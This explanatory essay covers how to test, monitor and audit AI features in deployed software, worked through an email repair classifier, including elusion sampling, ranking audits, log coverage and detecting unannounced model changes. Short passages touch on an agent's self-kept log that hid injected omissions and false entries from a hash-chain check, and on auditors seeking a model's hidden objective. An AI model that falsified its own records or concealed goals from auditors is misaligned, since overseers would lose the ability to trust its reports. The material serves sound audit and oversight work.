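A weak reviewer is better than none if the review adds to what the organisation would have done anyway. Defenders of oversight can also argue that this is the usual situation, because organisations will buy these tools with or without a review requirement. But the argument fails if the organisation would otherwise have tested the software properly. It also fails if the promise of a human check persuaded the organisation to use the software on cases where it otherwise would not have, which leaves the tenant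 worse off than if nobody had mentioned oversight.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the tool. This seems the right burden of proof, and it resolves much of the disagreement about design, because anyone who thinks that traffic lights or planted cases make reviewers effective can measure whether they do.

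A housing association might need only modest evidence to judge whether its review works. Reviewing the 1,000 doubtful messages costs £2,000 a month and saves at most £9,600, so it pays for itself only if officers catch at least 21% of the missed repairs. Anthropic's testers, at 13.6%, would have fallen short. If the association's officers do no better when tested with planted repair requests, it should stop describing their review as a safeguard and spend the £2,000 on something else, such as answering the tenants who reply "urgent".

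## Testing embedded features before release and in use

Planted messages test the officers, but the association also has to test the classifier. The figures so far assume 30 urgent repairs in the routine pile, a number nobody would know in practice. Officers open the 500 messages marked "urgent" and can count the 270 genuine ones, but to find out what the classifier missed, they have to read messages that everyone has skipped.

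### Release tests, monitoring and audits

A *release test* checks a feature, or a new version of one, before it reaches users. *Continuous monitoring* measures how the feature performs on real work. In an *outside audit*, someone independent of the provider and the deployer examines the feature.

| | Release test | Continuous monitoring | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Mostly the provider | The deployer, the provider or both | A regulator, a court's expert or researchers |
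| On what data | Prepared cases with known answers | Real messages, usually a sample | Cases that the auditor chooses or creates |
| Power to stop the feature | The provider can hold back the release | The deployer can switch it off, and the provider can withdraw it | Only if a law, court or contract grants it |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why release tests aren't enough. Testers mostly work in controlled settings that leave out much of real use, and a model may give different outputs for the same input. For example, a provider's test messages might include many reports of leaks, but none in which a tenant first mentions the leak in the sixth message of a thread about parking.

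A participant at one of NIST's three workshops for the report asked how monitoring differs from an audit, which the report lists as an open question. Independence seems the most useful way to tell them apart. The association is monitoring its own software when it picks 1,000 routine messages and finds no missed repairs. The check becomes an audit if an ombudsman picks both the messages and the people who read them, which gives the tenant more reason to believe the result.

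The report also leaves open when an AI feature in a commercial product is too small a change to need monitoring. The size of the change is a poor guide. For example, the association's classifier adds only one word to each message, but that word largely determines whether anyone reads it.

### Recall and the elusion test

*Recall* is the share of relevant items that a classifier finds. The classifier found 270 of 300 urgent repairs, so its recall is 90%. The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded items that should have been kept. The classifier discarded 9,500 items, including the 30 urgent repairs it missed, so its elusion rate is 0.32%.

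Lawyers use the elusion rate because they have the same problem as the association. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software now does much of the sorting, a process called *technology-assisted review*, and nobody reads most of the documents it discards. To check these documents, which lawyers call the *null set*, a reviewer reads a random sample and counts the relevant ones.

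Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022) quotes a US court as saying that a random sample of the null set "provides validation and quality assurance". The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a cooling fan worn around the neck, in which the parties disputed whether one of them had handed over all its relevant emails. The court appointed a special master, an outside expert who oversees part of a case. He worked with the parties on an order that required the plaintiff to redo some of its search and carry out elusion testing.

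Grossman and Cormack report in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved technology-assisted review, but that people still disagree about what counts as a reasonable process or an acceptable result. Court approval has therefore not settled how to test the software or how well it should perform.

### What a sample of 1,000 messages can show

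If officers read a random 1,000 of the 9,500 routine messages, they will find about three urgent repairs on average (1,000 × 0.32%). If they find exactly three, the best estimate is 28 or 29 urgent repairs among all 9,500 messages, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 83. The classifier's recall could be anywhere from 76% to 98%.

They may also find none. If *p* is the elusion rate and *n* is the sample size, the chance of this is roughly

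(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the elusion rate *p* is 0.32% and the sample size *n* is 1,000, the chance of finding no missed repairs is about 4%. The association can also calculate the highest elusion rate that would still give an empty sample 5% of the time. This is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 messages it gives 0.3%, which still allows about 28 missed repairs. An officer who reads 1,000 messages and finds no missed repairs can therefore conclude that recall is probably at least 90%, though the classifier may still miss some.

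Smaller samples provide much weaker evidence. An article on the legal site JD Supra criticizes many practitioners for using a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error regardless of their data. For this pile, those settings give a sample of about 370 messages, and around 30% of such samples would contain no urgent repairs. A margin of five percentage points on 9,500 messages is 475 messages, more than all the urgent repairs the association receives in a month.

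Another customary sample size is 2,399, which comes from using a 2% margin of error instead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the legal industry's "odd fixation" on the number. Reading 2,399 messages would cost the association nearly £4,800. If it found no missed repairs among them, the upper bound would fall to about 12.

A common rule is to accept the software's work if the sample contains no relevant documents, and otherwise retrain it and try again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this favours lucky samples. If the classifier never improves and keeps missing 30 repairs a month, it has a 4% chance of passing in any one month but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in a year. That pass would be due to luck, so an association should publish every attempt, not just the month it passed.

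Recall can also be poor despite a low elusion rate when urgent messages are rare. If the classifier missed 95 of the 300 urgent repairs instead of 30, the elusion rate would be only about 1%, but recall would be 68%. For anyone unsure which test to choose, Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used legal product, recommends one that estimates both elusion and recall, and notes that regulators often ask for recall. But when relevant documents are scarce, reviewers have to sample a great many documents to estimate recall usefully, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II*.

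ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look better than it is, and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already judged. In the inbox, officers might dismiss a real leak in the urgent pile as a false alarm, so the association should recheck some of the 230 false alarms. Officers can also overlook leaks in the test sample. If they catch 70%, the chance that they report none rises from 4% to about 11%. Two officers should therefore read each sampled message separately, without seeing the label.

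A random sample costs £2,000 and finds about three repairs, while the 1,000 most doubtful messages in the earlier example contained 24. The association needs to check the doubtful messages to catch errors, but they aren't typical of the pile, so it also needs a random sample to estimate the elusion rate. Taking the random sample quarterly would keep the cost down.

### Rare disasters and small groups of senders

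Random sampling is the wrong way to look for very rare errors. Suppose three of the 30 missed repairs involve something life-threatening, such as a smell of gas. A random sample of 1,000 messages would miss all three about 72% of the time. Officers would need to read about 6,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The association could instead work backwards from known emergencies. Its contractors' invoices show when they attended a gas leak or a burst pipe. Officers could look up the labels on the emails that led to 200 of these visits. If recall were 90%, the feature would have labelled about 20 of those emails "routine", far more misses than a random sample of 1,000 would reveal. The check leaves out tenants who never got a visit, probably the worst cases, so it is likely to overstate recall.

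Officers can also write 200 varied messages about gas and run them through the classifier. If it marks all 200 as urgent, the rule of three puts the failure rate for messages like these below about 1.5%. But tenants may describe the smell in ways the officers didn't think of.

Random samples can also miss errors that affect a small group of senders. In the earlier example, tenants writing in a second language accounted for 950 of the routine messages and 12 of the 30 missed repairs. A random sample of 1,000 messages would include about 100 of theirs, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none of the 12 missed repairs. If the association instead sampled 300 messages from this group, it would find about four missed repairs on average, with a 1% chance of finding none. It would first have to identify the group, which may mean recording tenants' languages.

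Even a very large study can provide little evidence about its smallest groups. Xu and colleagues ran more than 55,000 searches for their audit of Google's AI Overviews, but searches about beauty and fashion produced only five overviews, and searches about pets produced only six.

### Auditing a ranking

A ranking is harder to mark than a label because there is rarely one correct order. Auditors mostly examine what changes the order, or what real users see, in four ways:

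| Method | In the association's inbox | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | A test mailbox that receives prepared messages | What the program does under known conditions | What it does for officers with years of history |
| Donated user data | Officers share copies of the lists on their screens | What real users saw | Why they saw it, and whether volunteers are typical |
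| Paired queries | The same leak report in two wordings | That the wording changed the result | Which signal in the model was responsible |
| Internal access | The provider supplies the candidates and signals behind a list | Why a message came 60th | Anything the provider holds back |

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined scripted searches with paired queries. They collected 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, mostly from a public set of real Bing searches. For 157 yes-or-no questions, they wrote neutral, positive and negative versions, asking, for example, whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. A script typed the questions into Google on 8 and 9 April 2025 from a New York address, without logging in, so no user's history could affect the results. Checks from five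 locations showed no significant differences.

An AI overview appeared for about 86% of neutral and negative questions but only 76% of positive ones. Each topic was phrased all three ways, so differences in topic can't explain the gap. For the 118 topics where every version produced an overview, the researchers found no evidence that the overview took on the tone of the question.

They also compared overviews with featured snippets, an older box that quotes a single page. Of 322 results pages with both, about a third gave inconsistent answers, but only 1.8% were direct opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe". Another 18.7% gave different numbers, and the rest differed in other ways, such as how serious they made a risk sound. The comparison doesn't show which box was right, but a parent who sees the two disagree has a reason to check.

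The page code contained more than 150 overviews that Google had generated but not displayed. About 16% of these had low relevance, compared with 1% of the visible ones, so Google's filter seems to have removed some bad answers. Researchers who saved only what was on the screen would have had no evidence about the filter.

Xu and colleagues used scripts to run their searches but didn't pair them. Over 40 days, they ran each search in a fresh browser with no cookies, and just over half of the searches were about sports. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Wording doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who type a question often want something different from people who type a team's name. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how overviews vary between users with different histories.

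Saving sources too late can also make an audit inaccurate. For weather searches, the cited pages often changed before the researchers' software saved them, so correct overviews looked unsupported. An auditor of the association's inbox should save the ranked list and the messages at the same time.

The association could run a paired test itself. Officers write 200 leak reports, each in two versions, one in fluent English and one in the English of someone still learning it, and send them all to a test mailbox. Suppose only the fluent version reaches the first screen in 18 pairs, only the learner's version does in four, and both versions get the same treatment in the remaining 178. If wording made no difference, the 22 pairs treated differently should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The officers should also send some identical pairs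 to see how often the program treats identical messages differently.

### Checking a log for missing entries

The tests that exposed the gaps in Microsoft's Copilot logs suggest a general procedure:

1. List the actions that the log should record, using the provider's documentation.
2. Perform each action from a test account, and note the time and the item somewhere outside the program.
3. Wait for slow entries to arrive.
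4. Export the log and match its entries to the list.
5. Count the missing entries, the entries with missing details, and any entries for actions that nobody took.
6. Repeat with unusual wording and after every update.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes two measures that this procedure needs. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and *record fidelity* is whether the entries contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened. If the association performs 200 actions, finds entries for 190, and can identify the message or file in 171 of those, coverage is 95% and fidelity is 90%. An investigator could use the records of only 171 of the 200 actions, or 85.5%. An incomplete log like Copilot's could have high coverage but low fidelity.

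Unusual wording matters because testers tend to phrase requests in the usual way. A hundred requests that each included a link to a file would have missed the Copilot flaw, which appeared when a user asked for a summary without one. The rule of three would then be misleading, because its 3% bound applies only to requests like the ones tested. The association should vary the wording, the file type, the device and the way it starts each action. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends deciding what a log will be used to find out before checking its coverage, and reports that missing context is the most common obstacle.

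Testers also need a record that the program doesn't control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The paper also shows that an auditor can disprove a claim of good behaviour more easily than confirm it. One forbidden action disproves the claim, but confirming it takes independent records in which any such action would have appeared. Similarly, an auditor can prove that a log is incomplete by finding one missing entry, but can't be certain that it is complete, however many entries match.

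If the association's mail server records incoming mail separately from the AI feature, the association can check the classifier's log against that record. If the server received 10,000 messages in March and the log contains 9,960 labels, either 40 labels are missing from the log or the classifier skipped 40 messages. Software can make this comparison every night without test messages. The association still needs the manual test, because the totals could match even if the classifier failed to log a second label for the same thread.

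### Finding out that the model has changed

A provider can replace the model behind a feature without telling its customers. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a travel assistant that has recommended non-stop flights first for months, as instructed. After an unannounced update, it no longer always does so. The software reports no error, and weeks pass before anyone realizes that the update is why customers are unhappy.

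The most extensive figures come from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which monitored 189 connections to language models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. The researchers asked each model for a single token, which is a word or part of one, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible choices. Those probabilities shift when the model changes, even if the visible word stays the same. The researchers found nine likely changes across 14 connections at the provider Fireworks and none across 19 at OpenAI. They concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per model, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a standard benchmark.

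This method shows that something changed, but not whether the product got worse. It also requires the probabilities, which an email program is unlikely to give its customers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) assumes an ordinary user who can only send requests and see answers, and treats detection as a statistical test of whether the model is still the same. The association has even less information, because it sees only a label.

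It can still keep a *fixed test set*, a collection of old messages with agreed answers, and run it regularly. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between one version and the next:

*D* = the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 messages, of which 300 are urgent. Versions 4.1 and 4.2 each find 270 of the urgent ones, so their recall is identical, but 4.2 catches 15 leaks that 4.1 missed and misses 15 that 4.1 caught. If no other results change, *D* is 3%. Officers can read those 30 messages in an afternoon, and may find that all 15 new misses are leaks mentioned late in a long thread.

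*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small study, compared versions of Anthropic's Claude models on programming tasks and found regressions that an overall score would have hidden. Claude Sonnet 4 passed one test on one day and failed it the next, which the paper describes as a possible sign of an unannounced change in the provider's systems.

The difference could also be due to chance. *You've Changed* (2025) notes that the randomness in language models' output complicates the usual practice of rerunning old tests after an update. The association should first run the set twice on the same version. If two runs of version 4.1 give different labels to 1% of messages, a 1% difference between 4.1 and 4.2 is not evidence that the update changed anything. The association should also save the old labels, because the old version may no longer be available for a later comparison.

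A fixed set of test cases becomes outdated, and a provider that obtains it can tune the model to it. *RADE* therefore recommends a second set of fresh cases. For the association, these could be last month's messages, which would include messages about the first frost or from tenants of a newly merged landlord.

### Staged release and rollback

In a *staged release*, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users, checks the results and then extends it to more users. The release can start in *shadow mode*, where the new version labels messages alongside the old one but its labels have no effect. A *drift limit* is a result, agreed in advance, at which the release stops. *Rollback* means returning to the previous version.

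Staging a new version is much more useful to the provider than to the association because the provider handles far more mail. If the association tried the version on 1% of its mail, the test would cover 100 messages a month, about three of them urgent repairs. The same test across 1,000 similar customers would give the provider 100,000 messages a month, about 3,000 of them urgent repairs, which is enough to notice quickly if recall fell from 90% to 80%.

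However, the provider would have to know which messages were urgent. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that correct answers for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. The easiest substitute is to count how often users correct a label, but officers mostly correct false alarms. A new version that marked fewer messages as urgent would get fewer corrections and could seem better while missing more leaks.

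Rollback restores the old model but doesn't undo what the new one did to the inbox. It doesn't recall an acknowledgement promising an answer in ten working days, or recover a thread the program deleted. After a rollback, the association would need to run the old version on every message the new one had labelled and send an officer those the two versions labelled differently. It can do that only if the log records which version labelled each message.

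### Who sets the pass mark

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, calls for testing AI systems but leaves the acceptable result to the organisation. NIST's later documents follow the same approach:

| Document | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of a testing standard, July 2025 | Common concepts and a structure for testing | Requirements and objectives, which each organisation defines |
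| AI 800-2, draft, 2026 | Practices for automated benchmark tests | What score is good enough for a given use |
| AI 800-3, February 2026 | Statistical models of the uncertainty in test scores | How much uncertainty to accept |
| AI 800-4, March 2026 | A survey of the difficulties in monitoring | Baselines and limits |
| AI 200-2, draft, August 2026 | A four-stage method for designing a test | The objectives of the test |

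The 2025 outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, puts specific test methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature. The newest draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until 6 October. It helps organisations design their own assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests". Participants at NIST's workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. Rao and colleagues record the lack of such thresholds as a gap but suggest no figures.

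A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of test results from its scope. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. Neither article sets a numerical threshold or accuracy level. Grossman and Cormack wrote in June 2020 that no organisation certified either the tools used in legal review or the tests of those tools.

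Some sector rules do contain figures. US guidelines on hiring from 1978 treat a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. The association could apply the same threshold to recall. If tenants writing in a second language sent 40 of the 300 urgent reports and the classifier missed 12 of these, recall would be 70% for them and 93% for everyone else. The ratio would be about 0.75, which is below four-fifths. Under the guidelines, a result like this leads to closer examination but does not prove discrimination on its own, and it seems right to treat it the same way here.

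### Fixed numbers or case-by-case limits

Nobody can change a fixed pass mark after seeing the result. Without one, an association that has already paid for a classifier with 84% recall will be tempted to decide that 84% is enough. A fixed mark also lets a landlord compare two products, and it spares small organisations from setting a limit they lack the statisticians to defend.

But the same number can be too strict for one use and too lax for another. A recall of 95% would be excellent for finding parking queries, but with 300 urgent repairs a month, it would mean missing 15 of them. A provider can also reach almost any recall by marking more messages as urgent, even if officers then can't keep up. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to hit it.

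A reasonable compromise is to standardise the test and let each organisation choose its own error limit. Every organisation would draw its sample at random, write down its limit before checking the sample, use the same confidence level and report every attempt. It would also publish its limit and the reason for it. A landlord would then have to explain to its tenants why it considers 15 missed repairs acceptable, whereas a national pass mark would settle that question without them.

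Any limit also needs a check on how often it would give the wrong answer. Suppose the association decides to suspend automatic replies if a random sample of 1,000 routine messages contains eight or more urgent repairs:

| Missed repairs in the routine pile | Expected in the sample | Chance of suspending replies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (as now) | 3 | 2% |
| 60 | 6 | 30% |
| 100 | 11 | 82% |

The rule rarely stops a feature that is working as usual, and it would probably catch a collapse in performance, but it would miss a doubling of the errors in about 70% of tests. Lowering the limit to five would catch a doubling about three-quarters of the time, but would also suspend replies about one time in five when nothing had changed. False alarms at that rate may be tolerable if officers only have to approve replies for a week, but they would be too frequent if each one shut down the classifier.

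### When only the provider sees the model

The association can run most of these tests without seeing inside the model. It can sample the routine pile, send paired messages, compare the log with its own list and rerun old messages. But it can't see the signals behind a ranking, test an update before it processes tenants' messages, or keep the old version if the new one is worse.

An audit's success can depend on access to more than the outputs. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Testing from the outputs alone should reveal more about an email classifier, which is much simpler and whose auditor is more likely to be looking for missed leaks than a secret objective. Still, an auditor who finds that a message came 60th can't tell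 from the screen whether this was because of its wording, its sender or an out-of-date index.

Providers have fair reasons to limit access. Revealing ranking signals can help spammers, and the data may include other customers' mail. A neutral tester that keeps its test data secret can avoid some of these problems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme is starting with models that process both images and text, so it won't soon help with testing AI features in a repairs inbox.

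A group of landlords could do something similar on a smaller scale. If 50 associations each contributed 20 anonymised urgent reports, one independent tester could run the shared set of 1,000 on each email product without showing it to the providers. If a product missed none, the rule of three would put its failure rate for such reports below 0.3%. The set would also need many ordinary messages, because otherwise a classifier could pass by marking everything urgent.

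A new test mailbox has no history, so a program that learns from each user's habits may treat it differently from an inbox that officers have used for six years. Only the provider can remove this weakness. It could let a customer run test messages through a copy of the customer's real settings, with the version number attached. Xu and colleagues similarly ask Google for access designed for auditors, because studying 40 days of searches from the outside took them considerable engineering work.
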